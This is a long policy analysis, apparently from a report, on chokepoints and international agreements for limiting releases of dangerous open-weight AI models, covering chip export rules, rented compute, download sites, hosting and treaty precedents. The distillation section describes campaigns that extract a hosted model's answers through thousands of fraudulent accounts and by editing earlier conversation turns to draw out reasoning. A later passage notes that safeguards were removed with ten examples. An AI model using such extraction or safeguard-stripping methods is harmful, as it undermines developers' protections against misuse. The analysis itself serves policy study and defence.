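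The second case shows a weakness in both countries' treatment of hosted access. If American and Chinese developers sell it abroad without guarding against distillation, they help the outside developer catch up. But the ban also deprives that developer of new open models to study. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design, and a company that could no longer do this with the most advanced models might fall more than 18 months behind.

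Falling costs make the ban harder to maintain in every case. If they fell as fast as they did for GPT-2, matching a $100 million model would cost about $6 million after three years. Many more organisations could afford that, including some in countries that had no capable developer when the ban began. The two governments would have to keep persuading new countries to join, and each new country could ask for something in return.

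## Points where limits could be enforced without every developer's consent

A government that can't persuade a foreign developer to withhold its weights may still control something the developer needs, such as chips, or something users need after a release, such as the website that hosts the file. A chokepoint is a step on the way from training to use that few parties control and where someone could enforce a limit. Khawam thinks export controls can still work only at chokepoints.

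Limits could be enforced at six main points. Chips, rented computing and the outputs of stronger models are all used in training, so limits on them apply before a release. Limits on download sites, hosting companies and users' own hardware apply mainly afterwards.

### Advanced chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the most advanced factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and the Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls delay Chinese developers and raise their costs.

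The evidence on training is mixed. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within the first American export limits. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Chinese chips made by Huawei. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. But it points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model for far less than its American competitors spent, partly because DeepSeek used memory more efficiently.

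The shortage is easier to see when developers serve users. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit for almost three weeks because it had too few servers. But such a shortage also gives developers a reason to publish weights, so chip controls may weaken Chinese models while making their developers more likely to release them.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, uses scenarios to estimate the future ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies.

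| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals with China, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and fewer chip licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without the stricter enforcement, the gap in the second scenario would be sixfold in 2027, so enforcement doubles it. If the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it did for GPT-2, a developer with half the computing power needs about nine months longer to reach the same level, which would be a useful delay. By the same reasoning, a sevenfold gap should put Chinese developers about two years behind, but the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail by only months. This is partly because American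 companies use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to train models, and because Chinese developers save effort by learning from other companies' models.

Chip controls also don't restrict Meta, Amazon or Mistral, which can buy all the chips they can afford. Because the controls apply to computing power in general, a Chinese hospital or translation company faces the same shortage as a developer about to publish a dangerous model.

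Smuggling also weakens the controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian entities on a trade blacklist in November 2026. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. This would help enforce a limit on where chips go, but it would give no information about what their owners train on them.

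### Rented computing

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them by the hour in another country's data centre. Megaspeed offered Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, including in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American chip export rules did not clearly cover such rentals.

A new rule from BIS, the American export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to the chips. A company needs a licence to export or transfer them if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered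 in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a Chinese company with the whole allowance could repeat it in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in China's draft export rules, would take the same chips more than ten years at the speed assumed earlier. The rule should therefore hinder training new leading models much more than copying older ones.

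The new limit will do almost nothing about fine-tuning. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned a small model, Alpaca, in three hours on eight chips. Someone who adapts a published model to a dangerous task may need more than that, but still far less than the limit.

The rule places a considerable burden on lawful customers. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies have to identify their end users. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to linked data centres as if they were one, so operators may have to separate Chinese customers from others. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American-owned buyers are exempt, but a university in Singapore, for example, now needs permission.

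The November rule also formally abolished the control category for closed model weights that BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

An advantage of renting out computing power over selling chips is that a data centre's owner can cut off a tenant at any time, whereas nobody can switch off a chip that is already in Shenzhen. This is the appeal of the first scenario in Rhodium Group's comparison, in which American cloud companies would supply Chinese developers under supervision. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, also argued that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing. But a developer needs the rented chips only until training ends, so cutting off its account after it has published the weights achieves nothing.

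### The answers of stronger models

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many thousands of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Leading developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid competitors to use their hosted models this way.

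In 2026, Anthropic published several counts of what it considers illicit distillation of Claude. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Developer | When | Exchanges | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for these three developers together |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
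| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic gave the first Alibaba count to American senators. The second count comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the counts can't be added, and it isn't clear why the later one involves so many fewer accounts.

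Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from technical records, in some cases down to individual researchers. Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in accusing them, but others support the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

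ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the reporter's questions. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The reply defends the technique but doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic describes as fraudulent.

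The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a developer gained, because a small number of good examples can be enough to teach a particular skill. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text beside the trillions of words in a training run, but the Stanford team trained Alpaca on only 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in all. DeepSeek later used about 800,000 examples from R1 to improve much smaller models, and one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

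Distillation is hard to stop by limiting volume. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would still have got through. But detection can work. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which is the right time to act. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

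The closed developers control this chokepoint without needing a government. They can look for suspicious patterns, check customers' identities, and hide the reasoning steps most useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer defences, which stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Each defence makes access harder for honest customers. For example, Anthropic has tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them.

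Filters on hosted models offer some protection against distillation of the most dangerous skills. If Claude refuses to explain how to enhance a virus, a distiller can't collect the explanation, although it may still copy general reasoning or programming skills that help with dangerous work. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The only misuse case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that involved its strongest class of models was distillation.

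Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so chip controls limit it as well. That is partly true, since a developer still has to train its own model on the other model's answers. But distillation also reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, which weakens the same controls. None of these defences applies to open weights. Anyone can distil Kimi K3 on their own machines without Moonshot seeing it.

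### Download sites and the LLaMA leak

Most people download published model weights from Hugging Face or a few similar sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. These sites can remove a file or require people to identify themselves before downloading it.

In 2023, Meta asked hosting sites to remove leaked copies of its model weights. On 24 February, it had announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them only to researchers who applied. On 3 March, someone shared the weights through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files from one another without a central site holding them. Others then posted copies on Hugging Face, which removed them after Meta's request on 6 March. Later that month, GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a program for downloading the weights after Meta made a copyright complaint.

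The two sites did what Meta asked, but the weights stayed in circulation. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. By July, Meta had given up on restricting access and published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

The LLaMA leak is somewhat weak evidence about what would happen if a dangerous model leaked. Few people thought LLaMA was dangerous, so most had little reason not to share it, and Meta relied on copyright claims of uncertain strength. A criminal penalty might deter more people from sharing a model that could help someone develop a pathogen. But a determined minority would be enough to keep the file available, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to fear a lesser charge for downloading it.

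Removal also has to be quick, because someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download Kimi K3's 2,800 gigabytes in a little over six hours. A site could gain more time by checking very large models before making them public, much as Gregory Breit's committee read physics papers in 1940. That would delay harmless releases too, and a developer could avoid the check by releasing the weights on its own website.

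Removals burden lawful users who depend on a convenient and trustworthy source. Researchers compare models by downloading them from the same place, and a small company that gets a file from an unknown site risks installing an altered copy. A site would also struggle to recognise every modified version, because even slight further training changes the file.

### Companies that run open models

Many users never download a large open model but pay a hosting company to run it. The host sees their requests, so it has much the same control over how they use the model as a closed developer would. Lawfare mentions an American proposal that would target these hosts by making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

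*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recommends that policy concentrate on the places where people reach and misuse models, such as cloud services and identity systems, because AI resembles malware more than uranium. The comparison works better for hacking than for biology. A host may notice a suspicious pattern over the thousands of requests involved in hacking, but a few good answers could be enough to help someone misuse biology.

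Rules for hosts apply after release, but they could influence a developer's decision to publish. If American hosts were barred from offering any model that failed a safety test, Moonshot could earn less from the separate agreements its licence requires of large hosts. A developer that published mainly for prestige, or for users in China, would lose little from such a rule.

The rules would not affect people who run the weights on their own hardware or use a foreign host. A company that rents out bare machines, unlike one that offers a finished model, normally doesn't examine what its customers run. It can check who they are, but it can't easily filter their requests. If only some hosts check their customers, people with something to hide will choose the others.

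A ban on hosting would most hurt small businesses, universities and hospitals that can't afford their own servers. Requiring hosts to filter a narrow class of requests would burden these users much less and would stop many of the same criminals. A ban is justified only if filters fail often enough to outweigh the loss of hosted access to the whole model.

### The hardware for very large models

Some people think the size of the best open models is itself a safeguard. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a reasonable speed. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Users can often compress a model to half a byte per weight with a modest loss of quality, which would reduce K3's requirement to 10 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need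 three servers, or two with compression.

At around $35,000 a chip, the 16 chips in two servers would cost about $560,000, which a criminal company or a government could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. Renting both servers, at $4 per chip per hour, costs only $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. The model's size therefore offers real protection only if companies that rent out servers check their customers, and it offers none if a hosting company already runs the model for everyone.

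Smaller models also gain the same abilities later. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. K3 came close to the best closed models of July 2026 on the usual benchmarks. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a model of similar ability should run on a gaming graphics card between January and July 2027.

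Another estimate suggests a longer wait. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) found that the number of weights needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. A gaming card can hold a compressed model with roughly 50 billion weights, one fifty-sixth the size of K3. Matching K3's performance at that size would take almost six halvings, or about 20 months, until early 2028.

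Both estimates rely on general benchmarks, and the model size needed for dangerous skills may shrink at a different rate. Small models remember fewer obscure facts than large ones, so detailed knowledge of virology might take longer than programming skill to fit in a model that runs on a gaming card. Users can partly make up for this by giving a small model documents to read. Model size therefore seems to delay wide access by between half a year and two years. In that time defenders could fix software flaws, but they could hardly develop and distribute vaccines against many possible pathogens.

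### Limits in combination

Chatham House recommends combining limits on training, on hosted access and on who can rent cloud computing, because evading all of them is harder than evading one. How well this works depends on whether the limits apply to different steps or to different ways of taking the same step.

Someone who wants to misuse an open model needs both the weights and a computer to run them on. If removals leave 80% of would-be misusers able to find the weights, and customer checks leave half of those able to get the hardware, 40% can go ahead. But people can run a model by buying a server, renting one or using a host, and if a government blocks two of these options, most people can still use the third. Developers can similarly choose between buying chips and renting them, which is why the American chip controls had a serious gap until November 2026.

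The real share would probably be higher than 40%, because the people who can find a removed file are also the most likely to get past a customer check. All these limits also depend on governments with different interests. Chatham House points out that American and Chinese companies own most of the world's AI infrastructure, so a limit lasts only while the American or Chinese government is willing to maintain it.

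Limits enforced before a model's release can prevent it, but the current ones cover only some developers. Limits enforced after release can apply to any developer's model, including an American one, but they mainly stop less determined users.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Whom a limit reaches | What it can't reach | Lawful use it burdens | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | A few chip companies, and the governments over them | Developers in China and other restricted countries | American and European developers, chips already sold, Chinese-made chips | All advanced computing in those countries | Before release |
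| Rented computing | Data-centre operators | Chinese-owned developers that need more than about 760 H100 chips | Fine-tuning, and developers with their own chips | Overseas data centres and their customers, chip buyers in five more countries | Before release, for training |
| Answers of stronger models | Closed developers | Developers that copy hosted models | Distillation of open models | Students, researchers and start-ups that face extra checks | Before release |
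| Download sites | Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites | Users who rely on the main sites | Existing copies and file-sharing networks | Researchers and companies that need a trustworthy source | At release or after |
| Hosting companies | Cloud companies and specialist hosts | Users without their own servers | Private hardware and foreign hosts | Small businesses, universities and hospitals | After release |
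| Hardware for very large models | Chip sellers and companies that rent out servers | Users who can neither buy nor rent servers | Well-funded users, and smaller models with the same abilities | Universities and small companies | After release, until smaller models catch up |

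## Agreements between governments

Limits on chips, exports and hosting depend on governments with different interests, so a lasting limit on open releases would need those governments to agree. Arms-control treaties, the usual precedents, address a different problem. A country can hide a nuclear weapons programme for years, so inspectors concentrate on finding it. A government can also give up weapons it has already built, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

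An open-weight release is public the day it happens, but no government can undo it. An agreement between governments must therefore deter or prevent developers from publishing dangerous models.

As with companies, the less likely a government thinks a penalty is, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose a government gains 1 by letting a developer publish, and the other members impose a penalty only if the model turns out to be above the threshold. If the government thinks the chance of this is only 5%, the penalty has to be above 20. Deterrence is therefore weakest when a government sincerely but wrongly believes a model is below the threshold, which is the kind of mistake that causes the unilateralist's curse. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that without reliable measurements some judgements may be wrong, and that a model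 cleared under a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

To catch mistakes, members would need to let testers they all trust examine a model before its release. Three older agreements offer ways to get countries to accept such a rule.

### Trade measures: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough large consumers of ozone-destroying chemicals had ratified it, and its trade rules then made staying outside expensive. From 1990, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members. Later they stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and restricted imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of such products, joined in 1992.

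Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply with the protocol and money to help them do so. The protocol's fund had a first budget of $160 million over three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

A treaty on weights could similarly take effect once the United States, China and France had ratified it. Members could then refuse to sell AI chips or rent computing power to non-members, and could close their markets to hosted services from those countries. Poorer members could receive computing power in return for joining.

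The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails because each country's emissions add to the damage to the ozone layer. If countries responsible for 5% of the chemicals had stayed outside the treaty, its members could still have eliminated the other 95%. But restraint in publishing weights is a weakest-link good, meaning that one country's release can undo everyone else's restraint, so a treaty on it needs nearly every country with capable developers to join. Trade measures also stop goods at a border, whereas people can download a free file from anywhere. To press a country to join, members would have to threaten to withhold something else it wanted.

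### Coordinated suppliers: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, including China, which joined in 2004. The members have no treaty but agree on lists of sensitive items, which each applies through its own export laws. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who agree not to make the same sale without consulting it first.

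The equivalent for AI would be an agreement among the governments that control the supply of chips, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could refuse chips and rented computing to any developer that published a model above the threshold or rejected testing. If Singapore's data centres turned such a developer away, Malaysia's would too. The penalty would depend on what a developer did, whereas current American chip controls restrict Chinese developers whatever they publish and so give them no reward for restraint.

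An agreement to restrict the supply of AI chips would have to include China, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, because otherwise Huawei could supply the developers that other countries refused. Members would also have to apply the rules to friendly countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not do this in 2008, when it gave in to American pressure and exempted India from its main condition for trade, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

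Supplier controls can slow a weapons programme without stopping it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan used private companies in several countries to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such controls work reasonably well on physical goods that governments can trace, but much less well on software, which anyone can copy. Suppliers could therefore make it harder to train a dangerous model, but not to use one once somebody had published the weights.

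### Access in return for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

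The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Applied to weights, the bargain would require each government to stop its developers from publishing models above the threshold. In return, the countries with the best models would guarantee hosted access to them. This would be easier than the nuclear bargain in one respect, because a country can use a hosted model without receiving the weights, whereas learning to enrich uranium for power stations brings it closer to a bomb. The country might still distil some of the hosted model's abilities.

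Inspection would be harder for model weights than for nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. A developer can upload a set of weights in hours, so inspectors who found a dangerous model on a company's servers might have no time to stop its release. They would have to test the model before the developer was ready to publish it.

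The nuclear treaty has also caused resentment, because the recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century after promising to pursue disarmament. A treaty on weights would likewise let a few countries keep dangerous models that others could use only with permission.

### The talks between the United States and China

Any such treaty would depend on the United States and China, which have the most capable developers. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

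Accounts differ on whether President Xi's visit to Washington produced an agreement on AI. At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and would hold the next round of talks by November (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed to set up a channel but signed no text on how it would work. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the two governments had made progress on the dialogue and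 the channel by mid-October.

The announced terms do not mention weights. As the summit began, Hedlin (2026) remarked in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. A dangerous release could count as an incident, but a warning sent afterwards would only help the other country prepare for misuse.

A warning before release would be more useful, and recent practice leaves time for one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma. American and British government testers examined the model's hacking skills between those dates. If they had found something alarming, they would have had a few days to tell the Chinese government, which could have asked Moonshot to wait. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union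 to notify each other of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead.

A channel also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust remains an obstacle. Beijing might suspect that a warning about a Chinese model was an attempt to delay a competitor. Washington could make its warnings more credible by sharing the test behind them and applying it to American open models too.

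### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to act as an "honest broker" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, he set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact". The table lists these principles, based on *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and adds what each could mean for open weights.

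| Principle | What it could mean for weights |
| --- | --- |
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers withhold dangerous models, because nobody can step in once people have copies |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents | Developers give notice before a risky release |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Outside testers examine a model before its weights become public |
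| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Governments set a threshold for publication |

The second column is an interpretation. The announcement does not mention weights, and the principles are general enough for a government that supports open releases to sign them. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so the wording could become more specific.

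The institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a compact that members can revise as tests improve.

The G20 is a fairly good forum for an agreement on weights because its members include the home countries of all eleven developers listed earlier. But its declarations are not legally binding, and Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, where smaller developers have published models, are not members. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, so for now it is asking others to accept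 principles that it has not yet made binding at home.

### A proposal that does cover weights

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, treats the spread of dangerous AI as a form of proliferation. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, just as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

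Under the non-proliferation part of the strategy, governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences for sales, checks on where each chip is, and features in the chips that make smuggling harder. Companies would protect the weights of their most capable models from spies and disloyal employees. Developers would also build in safeguards against misuse and check the identity of customers seeking access to the most sensitive abilities.

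These measures work only if nobody publishes a comparable model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose open release for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

The strategy is better at explaining why rivals should cooperate than at settling disputes about particular models. Wang now leads AI at Meta, which decided on its own that Muse Spark Open met its conditions for release. That decision is consistent with the strategy if the model is below the danger level. But an agreement between governments couldn't work if it let each country's developers make that decision alone, because the most optimistic developer would again decide for everyone.

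The strategy also predicts that a state trying to gain a decisive advantage through AI would face sabotage, such as cyberattacks or even physical attacks on its data centres, and that this threat could deter it. Sabotage is a poor way to enforce a limit on releases, because an attack on a start-up's data centre could start a much larger conflict and would have to happen before anyone knew whether the developer planned to publish.

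### The sovereignty objection

Many governments want open weights because they can't train leading models themselves. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips needed for AI. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes also cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%. A country with almost no computing power of this kind can still download a trained model and adapt it to its own languages and laws.

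With hosted access, such a country depends on a foreign company and the government that regulates it. The American order of June 2026 showed this risk when it led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the European Union stressed digital sovereignty afterwards, and that a minister from the United Arab Emirates described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy". Lawfare notes that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to keep their own copies of open models and the hardware to run them, since the supply of new open models could also stop.

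Either the United States or China could move away from open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* presents China's October draft as a possible shift in that direction. An agreement between the two would close both sources of the most capable models at once, under rules that other countries had little part in writing.

Gomes also argues that restriction can make AI less safe. If people can't get a model through supervised channels, they may use smuggled chips, unapproved services or providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators see less of what they do. The evidence for this is indirect. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those employees were mostly breaking office rules to use public services, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would react to a treaty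 on dangerous weights. A better example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up in 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the American export rule of January 2025 would give countries ranked below the closest allies a reason to turn to open models.

The objection is strong against broad limits but weaker against a narrow threshold, because a ministry that needs a model to translate documents or answer questions about crops doesn't need one that can guide novices through making a pathogen. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks where a model's abilities are extreme. Poorer countries would also be among the worst affected by an engineered pandemic. In the COVID-19 pandemic, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine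 dose by the end of 2021.

Open weights also give countries less independence than supporters often suggest. Sharma points out that a country that builds on a Chinese model still depends on China for the next version, and often for chips, cloud services and training. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

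But a narrow threshold may widen over time. The same knowledge of biology can help with vaccines and with weapons, so a limit meant for pathogens might also deprive a national laboratory of its best research tool. Governments that have seen export rules change within months have reason to doubt a promise that the limit will never grow.

### Shared access

The simplest answer is to provide better open models below the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on a model's assessed risk. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Sharma recommends that the country offer these models with affordable computing power and financing, and says almost nobody is making that offer. China has been quicker. In July, Xi promised to promote Chinese open models and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries,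 according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026).

Models above the threshold would need a different arrangement, which could be based on one used for nuclear fuel. Countries feared that a supplier might cut off their reactor fuel for political reasons, so the IAEA set up a reserve in Kazakhstan. Since 2019 the reserve has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for members that lose their normal supply. An international body could run a few of the most capable models on servers in several regions, and keep them available to members if the developer's government withdrew access.

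Rich governments could afford the servers. At the rental price used earlier, a pair of servers that can run a compressed version of Kimi K3 costs about $560,000 a year, so ten pairs for each of 50 countries would cost about $280 million a year. That is several times the Montreal fund's initial annual budget. The estimate excludes staff, security and any payment to the developer, and ten pairs might not meet a large country's demand.

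Politics would be a greater obstacle. The United States would have to give up the power it used against Anthropic in June, and every additional site would give thieves another chance to steal the weights. Poorer countries would also remember COVAX, the programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. It planned to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022, while rich countries bought doses for themselves. A promise of access would be more convincing if the servers were running before the limit took effect.

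Gomes proposes moving the controls into the chips, so that developers could distribute weights widely while the hardware enforced agreed rules. Some of the chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that could prove facts about a computation, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model. Regional bodies such as the African Union would check compliance, and no government could disable chips on its own.

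This would give other countries a real share of control, but it would do little about small-scale misuse for many years. Chips without the processor will stay in use, and Gomes' first rule would record only training runs above a certain size. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Hardware rules could therefore help verify that nobody was secretly training a very large model, but they wouldn't make it safe to publish a dangerous one.

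Regional testing centres could start sooner because they don't need new chips. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. If scientists from Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia could repeat the tests behind a decision to withhold a model, their governments would have better grounds for accepting the decision, or could show that the danger was exaggerated. Those governments still wouldn't have a copy of the model that no foreign government could switch off. No agreement can give them one for a model above the threshold without allowing the loss of control that the agreement is meant to prevent.
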